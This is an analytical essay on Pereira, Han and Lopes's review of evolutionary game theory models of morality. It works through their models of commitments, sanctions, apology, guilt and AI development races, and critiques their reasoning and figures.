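# "Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals" by Pereira, Han and Lopes

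## What the article argues and the method behind it

*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* is a review article by Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han and António Barata Lopes about how human morality may have evolved. The journal *Entropy* published it online on 21 December 2021. It belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to give machines the capacity to make moral decisions and what that teaches us about morality. Pereira is an emeritus professor at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, Han is a computer scientist at Teesside University in England, and Lopes works for a Portuguese agency for vocational education and a group of Lisbon schools. They summarise about a decade of research, much of it their own, that used computer models of populations to find out when capacities such as keeping promises, apologising and feeling guilt help cooperation spread. They call it "an overview article,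 with no new results", and leave the equations and nearly all the numbers to the papers they cite.

*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (2021) uses AI methods other than machine learning. Pereira (2018), in *A machine is cheaper than a human for the same task*, an interview with the Portuguese weekly *Visão*, complained that most of what people call AI is data science, a technology for recognising patterns. Pereira's view of the field also includes imagining, arguing and proving theorems. The research behind the article has two branches, which Pereira (2021), in *From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality*, a talk given in Guimarães, called the individual and the collective realm. For individuals, Pereira's group used logic programming, in which a computer derives conclusions from facts and rules written by a programmer. They modelled single agents who judge whether an action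 is permissible or work out what would have happened had they acted otherwise. For groups, they used evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how strategies spread in a population when more successful ones are copied more often. Nearly everything in the article comes from this second branch, and its results rest on mathematical analysis and simulation.

The talk took its title from the subtitle of Pereira and Lopes's 2020 book, *Machine Ethics: From Machine Morals to the Machinery of Morality*. The phrase "machinery of morality" appears in the article only in the reference list, but it is a good short label for the idea. In *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, a synopsis of the book, Pereira describes moral rules as mechanisms that societies adopt to flourish over generations. If people understood these mechanisms well enough, they could build them into machines. Pereira thinks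 people do not yet understand them that well, and that trying to program them is a way of learning.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the copying rule

Pereira, Han and Lopes introduce the problem of cooperation with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player always does better by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The police hold two suspects, A and B, who cannot talk to each other. Each can confess or stay silent, and the sentences are as follows.

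| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 6 years each | A: 10 years, B: 2 years |
| **A confesses** | A: 2 years, B: 10 years | 8 years each |

If B stays silent, confessing cuts A's sentence from six years to two. If B confesses, confessing cuts it from ten years to eight. Confessing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so two self-interested suspects both confess and serve eight years each instead of the six they would have served if both had stayed silent. Pereira and colleagues attribute this to the suspects' uncertainty about each other, which is not quite right, because a suspect who knew the partner would stay silent would still serve four fewer years by confessing. Talking helps only if it changes what the suspects stand to lose, for instance through an agreement with a penalty for breaking it, which is how the authors' models of commitment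 work.

The prison sentences in the table make a valid Prisoner's Dilemma, but they have a small flaw as an example of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players play many rounds. In the usual notation, which *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* also follows, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. A Prisoner's Dilemma requires T > R > P > S. For the iterated game, theorists usually add that 2R must exceed T + S, so that a pair cannot do as well by taking turns to exploit each other. In the table, two silences bring 12 years in total, and so does one silence with one confession. Suspects who alternated would therefore average six years a round, the same as if both always stayed silent. A sentence of five years each for mutual silence would fix this. The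 flaw affects only the illustration, because the standard model of cooperation uses other payoffs. In that model, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b greater than c. Two cooperators earn 2(b − c) between them, and a cooperator with a defector only b − c, so the condition holds.

Evolutionary game theory models a population of players who, instead of reasoning like the suspects, each follow a strategy, meet one another and collect payoffs. From time to time a player changes strategy through social learning, which means imitating another player, and players are more likely to imitate those who earn more. Players also occasionally change strategy at random, which modellers call mutation. *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) sets out a common version in which imitation is accurate with probability 1 − μ, where μ is the mutation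 rate. Mutation keeps bringing back strategies that had died out, so a population of cooperators has to withstand the occasional free-rider, a player who benefits from others' cooperation without cooperating.

The article does not print the rule for imitation. The usual one, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, adopted from statistical physics, compares two players drawn at random. The first copies the second with probability

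p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(difference in payoff))),

where the difference is the second player's payoff minus the first's, and β, the intensity of selection, sets how much payoffs count. The rule still turns up in new work, such as *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026).

If half the players in a large well-mixed population, where anyone may meet anyone, stay silent and half confess, the sentences in the prison table average eight years for silent players (the mean of six and ten) and five for confessors (the mean of two and eight). Confessors therefore serve three fewer years on average. With β at 0.1, a silent player who looks at a confessor switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 57%, while a confessor who looks at a silent player switches with probability 43%. With β at 1, the silent player's probability rises to 95%. With β at 0, both probabilities are 50%, so strategies drift at random.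 When β is small, p grows almost linearly with the difference in payoff. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) lists this property along with the behaviour at the extremes.

At 57 to 43, the confessors gain ground slowly but steadily. Whatever the mix, a confessor serves at least two years less on average than a silent player, so the population moves towards universal confession, apart from occasional mutants. The average sentence rises from six and a half years to eight, even though each act of imitation was more likely than not to copy someone better off.

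Pereira and colleagues start from this result. They add a strategy with an extra capacity, such as recognising a partner's intentions or proposing an agreement before play, and usually reduce the player's payoff for using it. They compute whether the strategy spreads and whether cooperation rises, then compare the outcome with a population that lacks the capacity. Their account is loose in one respect, because it uses the same equations for genes passed on to offspring and for "memes", habits that people copy from one another. We therefore cannot tell from a simulation in which guilt spreads, for example, whether guilt is a product of natural selection or a custom that successful people made popular. That would take evidence from biology and history.

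### The case against statistics and imposed principles

The authors recommend this method partly because they distrust the alternatives. Pereira and colleagues argue that a system built to reproduce the choices most people make in moral dilemmas may perpetuate mistakes, because a society's customary solution can be a poor one, and that consensus "is not a reliable criterion for discerning the right thing to do". In the Guimarães talk, Pereira added that statistical methods cannot provide the people they affect with reasons that concern their own case. These objections apply to the statistics of moral opinion. The authors do not reject statistical methods in general, and describe their own as coming from statistical physics.

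A researcher might instead start from a moral theory and program the machine to follow it. Pereira, Han and Lopes expect that criteria taken from Kantian or egalitarian principles would make emerging injustices worse. They offer no example and cite no study to support this claim, which is the weakest step in their argument. The claim is also hard to reconcile with their abstract, where they hope for a fair distribution of the benefits of AI and warn against disparities of power and wealth. These are egalitarian aims that they did not derive from a simulation.

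Alan Turing suggested studying how a mind develops as well as the finished adult mind, and Pereira and colleagues want to study morality in the same way. They expect ethics to be a consequence of cognitive capacities that emerged as the human species developed. They therefore propose giving agents such capacities, letting them interact and learn from one another, and observing which ways of behaving last. They call this bottom-up because the principles emerge from the interactions instead of being built in. That is only partly true of any such model, since the modeller still chooses the game, the competing strategies and the cost of each capacity.

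Pereira, Han and Lopes cite no example of the opinion-based systems they reject, but a prominent one, Delphi, had been described in a preprint two months earlier. Delphi is a language model that predicts moral judgements. It answers "helping a friend" with "it's good" and "helping a friend spread fake news" with "it's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. They report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025) that its answers matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of examples outside the training data, against 79.5% for GPT-4. Critics doubted early on that the training data captured morality at all. Talat and colleagues pointed out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that Delphi calls it bad to drink soy milk if one is allergic to soy, which is medical advice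 rather than a moral judgement.

The worry about perpetuating mistakes was justified. Jim Davies, a cognitive scientist, tried Delphi for his article *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (Nautilus, 2022) and found that it approved of telling a Christian that God does not exist but disapproved of telling a Muslim the same. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi more systematically on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of cases overall and in about 6% of those concerning social and economic status.

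Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce the failures by adding training examples chosen to counter injustice, as a stand-in for guidance from principles. The failure rate fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. This is modest evidence, since crowdworkers still supplied the judgements, but it goes against Pereira, Han and Lopes's expectation that imposed principles would make injustice worse. Jiang and colleagues also call their method bottom-up, meaning that it starts from many people's judgements of particular cases, but they concluded that machines need top-down constraints as well. They took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted principles and considered judgements to correct each other.

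Researchers still usually test the morals of language models by comparing their answers with human opinion, although philosophers increasingly doubt this method. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 studies published between 2020 and 2025 for *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. In 52 studies, researchers scored a model's verdicts against a reference standard, such as crowd or expert judgements. In only 10 did they check whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of any reference answer. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, so there is no single correct answer to score against. Another concern is whose opinions a model has absorbed. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reported a study in which language models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and misjudged those of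 other societies. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), the philosopher Joshua May and researchers from Google DeepMind argued in *Nature* the same year that existing tests do not prove moral competence.

Pereira and colleagues were therefore right about a limit of opinion-based systems, and the people who build and test such systems now largely accept it. But that limit doesn't show that a population model can do the job better. A model of cooperators and free-riders cannot answer whether one may ignore a phone call from a friend, a question to which Delphi does give an answer, good or bad.

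### From what spreads to what is right

The objection to consensus can also be raised against Pereira, Han and Lopes. Most people's approval of a practice doesn't establish that it is right, and neither does a strategy's spread through a population, which depends on payoffs and imitation. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make the point about approval against the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. They reject what they call morality by majority rule, and give the example of slavery, which was wrong however many people supported it. Their general principle is that nobody can derive values from facts. Slavery also persisted for centuries in many societies, so the example counts equally against inferring rightness from evolutionary success.

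Many bad strategies win in Pereira, Han and Lopes's own models. Confession takes over in the prisoner's dilemma, and in one of their models of apology, players who make insincere excuses and give up little in doing so come to dominate. Pereira and colleagues do not conclude that insincerity is right, so they must be judging strategies by something other than how widely they spread. In practice, they use the level of cooperation and the benefit to the group. That standard is defensible, but it is a moral principle they brought to the models from outside, which is what they fault in the top-down approach.

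Cooperation is not always good, either. In the prison story, the two who "cooperate" are suspects concealing a crime, and the rest of society might well prefer that they confessed. Pereira came close to conceding this in the 2018 interview, when he said that religion and morality evolved to create cohesion within a particular group and that humanity does not yet see itself as one group. A process that produces loyalty inside a group can also produce hostility towards outsiders.

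David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. More recently, philosophers have asked whether evolution undermines morality. Richard Joyce, whose book *The Evolution of Morality* Pereira and colleagues cite, argued that natural selection could have given people moral beliefs whether or not any of them were true, and that people who learn this are no longer justified in holding them. In 2006, Sharon Street posed a dilemma for those who think moral truths exist independently of human attitudes. If selection shaped people's values without regard to such truths, the values could be correct only by a remarkable coincidence. The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could detect the truths, but Street argued that this is a scientific hypothesis, and a worse one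 than the hypothesis that certain attitudes helped ancestors to reproduce.

David Enoch argued in a 2010 reply that survival is at least somewhat good, and that selection pushed people's values in roughly the right direction by leading them to value what promotes survival. Pereira and colleagues could make the same argument about cooperation, but they would have to assume that cooperation is good, because no simulation can establish that.

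A better defence is to claim only that the models explain why creatures like humans have moral capacities, and to leave the justification of particular moral verdicts to other methods. Babic and colleagues illustrate the difference between explanation and justification with the case of John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the transfusion service will test it. His reason explains what he did but does not justify it, since he could have gone to a doctor without putting anyone at risk. An account of how guilt spread through a population likewise explains guilt without justifying it. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, argues similarly that brain research can show what processes support a kind of moral thinking but cannot show that the resulting judgements are true.

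Even on the modest reading, the models are useful for moral questions. Once people have agreed on a goal, it matters a great deal which rules would still work when some people free-ride. For example, someone who already wants more cooperation can learn from a model that a certain penalty is too weak to secure it.

Much of the article fits this reading. Pereira, Han and Lopes say that they identify the stable states towards which populations evolve, and the starting conditions and rules that lead to those states. Their comparisons of populations with and without a given capacity are also explanatory, as is their hope that models will expose the limits of people's self-understanding.

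Other passages make stronger claims. In the introduction, the authors criticize consensus as a guide to the right thing to do, then present their own studies as looking past such limitations, which suggests that the studies are a better guide to it. Later they recommend training prisoners to think about what they might have done differently, partly because guilt raised cooperation in a simulation. In the *Carousel* synopsis, Pereira describes guilt as useful and, within a few lines, calls it a "justified result of our evolution".

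In the abstract, the authors promise conclusions that hold regardless of cultural differences, but the article contains no data from any culture. In the closing section, they write that their work demonstrates that moral capacities are necessary for spotting free-riders, recognising intentions and feeling guilt. This is partly true by definition, since recognising intentions requires the capacity to recognise them. If they mean that cooperation itself needs these capacities, their models cannot show it. A simulation can establish that guilt or commitment is enough to sustain cooperation under stated conditions, but cooperation can also arise in other ways. Martin Nowak's 2006 review of five rules for the evolution of cooperation, which the authors cite, includes kinship and social network structure, both of which can support cooperation among organisms that never apologise or make promises.

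## Models of agreements, penalties and AI races

Many of the article's models build on *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013), which lets players agree to cooperate before they play a Prisoner's Dilemma. The game is played only once, so a player cannot draw on a partner's record or threaten to retaliate later. Whoever proposes an agreement pays an arrangement cost, ε. A partner who accepts and then defects owes the proposer compensation, δ. If the partner refuses, the two do not play and both get nothing.

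### The commitment model

Each player follows one of five strategies. Cooperators always cooperate and accept any agreement. Defectors always defect and refuse agreements. Proposers offer an agreement, pay for it, and cooperate if the partner accepts. Fake committers accept agreements and then defect. Commitment free-riders cooperate when another player has proposed and paid for an agreement, and otherwise defect.

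The table gives the payoff to the player in each row when b = 4, c = 1, ε = 0.4 and δ = 2. When two proposers meet, only one of them pays for the agreement, so each pays half on average.

| | Proposer | Cooperator | Defector | Fake committer | Commitment free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| **Cooperator** | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Defector** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
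| **Fake committer** | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Commitment free-rider** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A strategy is risk-dominant over a rival if it earns more against an even mix of the two, and such a strategy tends to take over in a large population. To test this for proposers, add what a proposer earns against another proposer to what it earns against the rival, and compare the sum with the rival's earnings against the same two opponents:

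- Against defectors: (b − c − ε/2) + 0 > 0 + 0, so ε < 2(b − c).
- Against commitment free-riders: (b − c − ε/2) + (b − c − ε) > (b − c) + 0, so ε < 2(b − c)/3.
- Against fake committers: (b − c − ε/2) + (δ − c − ε) > (b − δ) + 0, so δ > c + 3ε/4.

Commitment free-riders set the effective limit on ε, because they get the full gain from cooperating with a proposer while the proposer alone bears ε. With b = 4 and c = 1, the limit is 2. At ε = 0.4, the compensation must exceed 1.3.

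Even when proposers meet both conditions, they do not earn the most in every population. In a population made up almost entirely of proposers, a commitment free-rider earns 3 and a proposer 2.8, so free-riding spreads at first. Once commitment free-riders pass about 7% of the population, they meet and defect against one another often enough for proposers to earn more. Plain cooperators always do slightly better than proposers because they accept every agreement and never pay for one. As they replace proposers, they leave the population open to defectors, whom proposers can then displace. Han and colleagues found this cycle in a simulated population of 100, but when ε was small, the population still consisted entirely of proposers most of the time.

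Proposers can bear a much higher arrangement cost if they ask partners to pay half and refuse to play with anyone who won't. A commitment free-rider who refuses then gets nothing, and one who agrees bears the same cost as the proposer. In both cases the proposer only needs b − c − ε/2 > 0, so the limit on ε rises to 2(b − c), or 6 in the example. The compensation required falls to c + ε/4, or 1.1.

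The 2013 paper also compares agreements with costly punishment, in which a player pays ε after the game to take δ from a defector. At a cost of about 0.05, punishers needed a penalty of about 14 to match the cooperation that agreements achieved. If this result uses the same payoffs as the paper's main figures, b = 2 and c = 1, the penalty was seven times the benefit of a cooperative act. With those payoffs, proposers become risk-dominant once δ exceeds about 1.04, though this is a weaker condition than matching a given level of cooperation. Agreements have an advantage because defectors refuse them and so can't exploit proposers, whereas punishers can respond only after a defector has taken the benefit. When the cost of arranging an agreement is high, however, punishment works better than unshared agreements because it also penalizes commitment free-riders.

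Pereira and colleagues write that raising the penalty achieves nothing more once it roughly equals the arrangement cost plus the *benefit* of cooperation. In the 2013 paper, the sufficient compensation is roughly the arrangement cost plus the *cost* of cooperation. With the numbers above, the article's threshold is 4.4 and the 2013 paper's is 1.4. The derivation supports the 2013 formula.

Pereira and colleagues also warn that excessive penalties have side effects, such as making cooperators unwilling to pay for agreements. The 2013 model does not support this. Only fake committers pay the compensation, and only to proposers, so raising it can only help proposers. In the simulations, the number of proposers levelled off instead of falling. A harsh penalty could do harm if honest players sometimes defected by mistake, but the one-shot model has no mistakes. Pereira and colleagues added mistakes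 later, in their models of apology.

The model assumes that someone can force a cheat to pay compensation. If proposers collect only half the time, the compensation in the example must exceed 2.6 instead of 1.3. In *Words are not Wind*, Krellner and Han (2023) tried to avoid this assumption by having onlookers judge players' behaviour, so that reputation would hold people to a joint commitment.

### Intentions, punishment and public goods

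Agreements would be unnecessary if players could tell what their partners were going to do. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, according to Pereira and colleagues, players who can recognise intentions prevail over those who cannot, even when recognition has a cost. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015) combines intention recognition with agreements in the one-shot game. A player using the new strategy predicts the partner's move with a confidence drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Above a threshold the player acts on the prediction, and below it the player proposes an agreement, so a threshold of 0.7 means proposing in 70% of encounters. An intermediate threshold worked best. Cooperation increased most when agreements were costly or hard to enforce, conditions in which players who always propose agreements do badly.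 Han and colleagues assume that more confident predictions are more often right, so their result shows the value of accurate prediction but not how players could achieve it.

Defectors can use punishment against cooperators, a weakness that agreements avoid. Researchers call such punishment antisocial. In organised crime, for example, people who cooperate with the authorities may suffer for it. In a 2016 conference paper that Pereira and colleagues summarise, Han modelled a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which some players proposed agreements and others punished, including antisocial punishers. Cooperation and the punishment of defectors evolved together despite the antisocial punishers, who had little power over proposers because only players who broke an agreement owed compensation. Punishers of defectors then often displaced the proposers, because they sustained cooperation among themselves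 without paying for agreements. The two mechanisms together produced more cooperation than either alone, which fits the view in Han and Lenaerts's *A synergy of costly punishment and commitment in cooperation dilemmas* (2016) that they are complementary.

In larger groups, one person's refusal can spoil an agreement for everyone. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts studied this with a public goods game, in which players contribute to a common pot that grows in value and is then shared equally, even with those who contributed nothing. Players who propose an agreement can respond to a refusal by abandoning the project, or they can go ahead and pay to restrict what non-contributors receive. Both responses supported cooperation when agreements cost little. As groups and benefits grew, restriction did better, even when it was quite expensive. A likely reason is that a large group that insists on unanimity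 will usually end up with no public good. If each person agrees with a probability of 90%, a group of five reaches full agreement 59% of the time and a group of twenty only 12%.

### The AI race model

Pereira and colleagues apply the same method to competition between AI developers. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers who race through a fixed number of steps, W, towards a large prize, B, such as dominance of a market. A safe developer pays for precautions and completes one step per round. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and completes s steps per round, but with probability p suffers a disaster and loses all its earnings. Developers who finish together split the prize. They also earn a smaller income every round, which the paper treats as negligible in a short race.

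Two safe developers each earn B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast, so each earns (1 − p)sB/(2W). Safety is better for the pair when the first amount is larger, which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

What spreads by imitation is another matter, because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one wins the whole prize, worth (1 − p)sB/W per round, and the safe one gets none of it. Applying the test for risk-dominance and cancelling B/W leaves 1/2 > (1 − p)(s + s/2), or

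p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, disaster is so likely that developers choose safety without being told to. Below 0.33, they cut corners, and in the model they are right to. Between the limits is the dilemma zone, where both developers would do better if both were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe. The authors see a case for regulation only in this zone. With five developers, the upper limit rises to 0.94, because a single unsafe developer can beat the rest. Reciprocity doesn't help. A developer who starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move does no better than one who is always safe, because in a short race the unsafe rival's early lead is enough to win.

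In a long race, income from each round matters more because the prize is distant, and the advice can reverse. Suppose the market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1, and nobody detects unsafe work. Two safe developers then earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each, so unsafe development pays better for both when p is below 0.5. But developers who reciprocate safety prevail once p exceeds 0.25. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking when p is between 0.25 and 0.5.

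These recommendations depend heavily on the authors' choice to average payoffs over rounds, which makes the same prize worth 1.5 times as much to a developer who finishes 1.5 times as fast. That is reasonable if developers can go straight on to another race. If the prize comes only once and its date does not matter, two unsafe developers share the same B as two safe ones but risk losing it. Safety is then better for the pair at any level of risk, and the low-risk zone disappears.

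A more serious problem is that "social welfare" in this model means the average payoff of the developers, which leaves out customers and the public. In the baseline version, a disaster hurts only the developer who caused it. Han and colleagues also tested versions in which a safe rival loses some or all of its earnings, and found the same limits for short races. This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left for a disaster to destroy. In long races, sharing the damage made unsafe development more common, because it lowered the return on being safe.

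Counting harm to outsiders would greatly change the short-race limits. Suppose that a disaster also does the public harm worth nine times the prize. Adding that loss to the comparison between two safe and two unsafe developers lowers the lower limit from about 0.33 to 0.033. Most of the authors' innovation zone would then fall in the dilemma zone.

The authors also assume that any developer may race against any other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) replaced this well-mixed population with networks. On a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, the results hardly changed. On networks in which a few developers have very many connections, unsafe behaviour fell across almost the whole range of risks and speeds. Cimpeanu and colleagues concluded that regulators could concentrate on a well-connected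 minority.

In every version of the model, developers have to learn from experience which strategies succeed, by watching and copying others over many races. This is plausible for a succession of ordinary products, but much less plausible for a single race whose first disaster might be irreparable. Researchers have since had people and language models play the race game to see how they behave.

### Rewards, sanctions and pledges

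In the original model, an unsafe developer who is caught loses only that round's income, which hardly matters in a short race for a large prize. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives safe developers ways to change their rivals' speed. They can slow down an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge, or speed up a safe one. Either action also slows the developer who takes it.

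If a sanction slows both sides by the same amount x, the risk level above which sanctioning developers beat unsafe ones falls from 1 − 1/(3s) to about 1 − 1/(3s − 2x). For s = 1.5 and x = 0.75, it falls from 0.78 to 0.67. If the sanction is strong enough to halt the race altogether, sanctioning developers beat unsafe ones throughout the dilemma zone. So even an inefficient sanction can improve safety, whereas in ordinary social dilemmas punishment usually works only if the punisher loses little by it. A sanction that slows the punisher a little and the rival a lot also suppresses unsafe development in the low-risk zone, which the authors call over-regulation.

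Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient by more than they slow down the giver. In one example, a reward slows the giver by 1.5 and speeds up the recipient by 3, and rewarding developers then beat unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 0.44. But rewarding developers remain rare, because a safe developer who accepts rewards and gives none always does better. They displace unsafe developers, and ordinary safe ones then replace them. Rewards did not cause over-regulation, so Han and colleagues prefer them when a technology's risk is unknown, and prefer sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

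Regulators often don't know how risky a technology is until it is already widely used. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) proposed pledges as a way to avoid this problem in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. Before a race, two developers can agree to act safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. If a developer then breaks the pledge, the other developer or an outside institution penalises it by slowing it down. Developers that decline the pledge can take risks without penalty.

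With an unsafe speed of 1.5 and a sanction that takes away 1, developers who openly took risks dominated when risk was low. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers who pledged, kept their word and punished cheats won. At high risk, developers worked safely without any pledge. Sanctioning all unsafe work did worse. Sanctions that burdened the punisher little discouraged risk-taking in the low-risk zone, while those that burdened the punisher heavily left too much of it in the dilemma zone. Developers who pledged and cheated could survive if punishment was inefficient. These results cover only short races between two developers.

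This scheme is appealing because nobody has to estimate the risk in advance. But it uses the same narrow definition of welfare. Leaving developers alone when they take risks openly is harmless only if they bear the consequences themselves, and many of the people put at risk by a dangerous AI system would have had no say in whether its developer signed.

### More cooperation and more welfare

Pereira and colleagues often infer greater social benefit from higher cooperation. They write, for example, that combining agreements with punishment contributes to social welfare because it increases cooperation. Han later examined this inference with Duong and Perc in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) and found that it often fails. They define welfare as the population's total payoff after subtracting every cost of the mechanism, including what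 an institution spends.

They simulated 50 players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. Some cooperators could also pay 1 to punish a defector or reward another cooperator. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, but reward usually produced more welfare, and making punishment more powerful tended to reduce welfare. Punishing lowers both players' payoffs. A cooperator and a defector together earn 1, but if the cooperator then pays 1 to take 3 from the defector, their total falls to −3, below the 0 that two defectors would earn.

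This comparison favours reward, because a gift that costs 1 and delivers 3 adds 2 to the total payoff. That objection applies less to the results for institutions. Han and colleagues found that welfare could benefit even when an institution spent about 1.4 for every unit of reward it delivered. At that rate, welfare was highest with a moderate reward and only about half the population cooperating. With an efficient punishing institution, welfare peaked at about 80% cooperation. Raising cooperation further cost more than the benefits it produced.

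The study does not model agreements, but the payoffs in the 2013 paper allow a rough check. Compensation passes from one player to the other, so unlike punishment, it does not lower their total payoff. Agreements reduce the total only by the arrangement cost. More cooperation does bring more welfare in a population of proposers with b = 4, c = 1 and ε = 0.4, where everybody earns 2.8 per encounter, compared with 0 if they all defected and 3 if they cooperated without agreements.

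Cost sharing weakens the link, because it allows proposers to dominate at a much higher ε. At ε = 5, still below the limit of 6, everybody cooperates but each player keeps only 0.5 of the possible 3. Even that figure is too high if enforcement is costly. Han and colleagues point out that agreements usually need a third party to make people comply or to publicise who has broken their word, and the 2013 model leaves out the cost of one. Two follow-up studies, *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) and *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026), maximise welfare itself, though again for institutional incentives and not for agreements between players.

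## Models of apology, guilt and counterfactual thinking

Players never make mistakes in the one-shot commitment model, so anyone who breaks an agreement does so intentionally. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) extends agreements to the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and adds mistakes. In a population of 100, players do the opposite of what they intend with a fixed probability, tested up to about one move in ten. After every round the game continues with probability 0.9, so an encounter lasts ten rounds on average. A proposer pays the arrangement cost ε only once per encounter. The agreement holds until somebody defects and pays the compensation δ. The main settings are b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.25 and δ = 4.

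Mistakes greatly shorten agreements in this game. If each player errs in 10% of moves, both cooperate as intended in 81% of rounds, and an agreement between two honest players lasts 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.81), or about 3.7 rounds. With errors in 1% of moves, it lasts about 8.5 rounds.

### Revenge, apology and forgiveness

When players could not apologise, the most successful ones proposed agreements, cooperated while they lasted, and defected in every round after a breach. This strategy, which the authors call revenge, did better than refusing to play on and usually better than tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. In the version where players always kept playing after an agreement failed, they still cooperated about 60% of the time, more than players who had no agreements. The threat of revenge probably deters cheats, who lose δ and all the cooperation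 that would have followed, but honest players who defect by mistake lose the same.

An offender can apologise by paying the partner an amount γ, after which the partner forgives and the agreement continues. A cheat can exploit this by defecting on purpose and apologising every round. Against an honest partner, the cheat earns b − γ per round instead of the b − c from cooperating, while the partner gets γ − c. If b is 2, c is 1 and γ is 0.5, the cheat earns 1.5 instead of 1, and the partner loses 0.5. When γ was less than c, such cheats took over, and cooperation fell below the level achieved with revenge alone.

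Honest proposers are risk-dominant over cheats who also propose agreements if γ > c, and over cheats who only accept them if γ > c + 3ε/4. The second formula is the one-shot model's formula for compensation, with γ in place of δ. It gives a minimum γ of 1.19, but it counts the whole arrangement cost against a single round. If the cost is spread over ten rounds, the minimum is only about 1.02. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, later used a method that allows several strategies to coexist. They found that the cheats who exploit low-cost apologies are those who accept agreements and so avoid the arrangement cost.

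The upper limit on γ is less strict. Both partners err equally often, so a player who accepts apologies but never makes any can expect to collect γ about as often as they pay δ while the agreement lasts. The player gains from these payments only if γ is larger than δ, and even then their own first mistake ends the agreement. This probably explains why apologisers did best when γ lay between c and δ, yet at the higher error rate still dominated until γ reached about 7, above which revenge won again.

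In another version of the 2015 model, players chose how large an apology to offer and the smallest one they would accept. It was always a bad strategy for a player to demand a larger apology than they offered, presumably because two players who do so can never forgive each other.

Pereira and colleagues reverse one of these results in the review article. They write that forgiving agents do better only when the cost of commitment is high enough relative to the benefit of cooperation. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues wrote that forgivers do better only when the benefit is high enough relative to the cost, and they were discussing free apologies, which amount to forgiving without any apology. The Martinez-Vaquero version makes more sense, since a relationship is more worth saving when cooperation brings more benefit. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also found that apology and forgiveness mattered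 less when the benefit was low.

In this model, an apology is "sincere" if its cost, γ, is high, whether or not the apologiser regrets anything. γ could equally be a fine that keeps a contract in force.

### Social and non-social guilt

Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to model the feeling behind an apology. Each player has a guilt level, g, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each wrongdoing, and a guilt threshold, G. Once g reaches G, the player can relieve the guilt through apology or self-punishment, which lowers g by 1 and costs κ. Nobody receives κ, unlike γ in the apology model. The study concentrated on players with an infinite threshold, who never feel guilty, and players with a threshold of zero, who feel guilty after a single defection.

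The important type of guilt-prone player defects in the first round, feels guilty, and cooperates from then on. A player with non-social guilt does this whatever the partner feels. A player with social guilt feels guilty only if the partner has done nothing wrong or feels guilty about doing wrong. This player therefore keeps defecting against a defector who feels no guilt, and incurs no penalty.

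The table shows the row player's total payoff over ten rounds with b = 2 and c = 1, assuming no payoff is deducted for finding out what the partner feels.

| | Cooperator | Defector | Non-social guilt | Social guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 10 | −10 | 8 | 8 |
| **Defector** | 20 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| **Non-social guilt** | 11 − κ | −9 − κ | 9 − κ | 9 − κ |
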